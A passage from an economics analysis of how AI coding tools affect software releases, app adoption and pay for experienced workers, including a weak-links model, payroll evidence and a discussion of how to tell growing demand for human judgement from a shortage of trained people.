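| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The weak-links model predicts this gap if people remain essential in the later stages. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

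A simple case shows how strong a limit this is. If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, and the effort stays fixed, then multiplying the code by A multiplies the stage's output by

(0.5/A³ + 0.5)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. At that point, the firm can gain only from more or better human effort, so it should be willing to pay for that effort.

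However, that effort isn't all judgement. Preparing a release also takes testing, coordination and routine work, and machines may soon do some of this. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the gain has already tripled as tools have moved into later stages.

Customers can be a bottleneck too. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. It isn't clear from the data whether many of them weren't worth making, which would be a failure of judgement, or whether users need more time to find them.

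In the payroll data, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. If employers were paying for scarce human judgement, we might expect experienced developers' pay to have grown faster. But firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of the young developers who remained.

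#### Who leads the work

Machines are also beginning to direct some of this kind of work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs outside confirmation. It also covers only one company, which has unusual access to its own technology.

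Even if the figure is accurate, people may not be leading less work than before. Their share fell from about 99% in February to 74% in August, but the amount they led would be unchanged if total work grew by a third over those six months. The figure does suggest that projects will not always need a person to lead them, which gives employers a reason not to assume they will always have to pay someone to do so.

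### A lasting price or a temporary premium

If pay for experienced people starts to rise, it could be because employers value judgement more or because fewer people have it. Suppose 1,000 lawyers check machine-drafted contracts for 60 pounds an hour. If clients come to want many more contracts checked, 1,300 lawyers might be doing this work for 80 pounds an hour ten years later. If demand stays the same but firms stop training juniors, there might be only 700 lawyers who can still do the work, and they might also charge 80 pounds.

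In the first case, people who learn the skill can expect higher pay. In the second, people who trained before the change earn a premium because nobody is replacing them. That premium could last for decades if no firm will pay to train newcomers, or disappear within months if a machine learns to check contracts. Catalini, Hui and Wu predict the second case in their pipeline argument.

Researchers need data on both pay and the number of workers to distinguish growing demand from a shortage of trained people. Growing demand raises both, while a shortage raises pay as the number of workers falls. So far, the number of experienced workers in occupations exposed to automation has grown, but their base pay has barely changed relative to other workers', so neither pattern is clear.

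The pay records would have to include bonuses and shares, and follow the same people over time, so that departures of low-paid workers don't look like pay rises. They should also allow comparison between generations. If ten years' experience eventually raises pay as much for people who start work in 2026 as it did for those who started in 2010, employers will still be paying for judgement in a generation that trained with AI. If new models lower experienced workers' pay soon after they are released, the earlier premium was only for work that machines couldn't yet do.

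A training shortage would take much longer to appear. In Gan's model, the number of senior evaluators doesn't change until the missing beginners would have become senior, and half of the eventual fall then takes about 21 years. Any long cut in junior hiring would reduce the number of seniors. So to show that people had also missed the practice that builds judgement, researchers would need evidence that each senior worker had become worse at catching mistakes.
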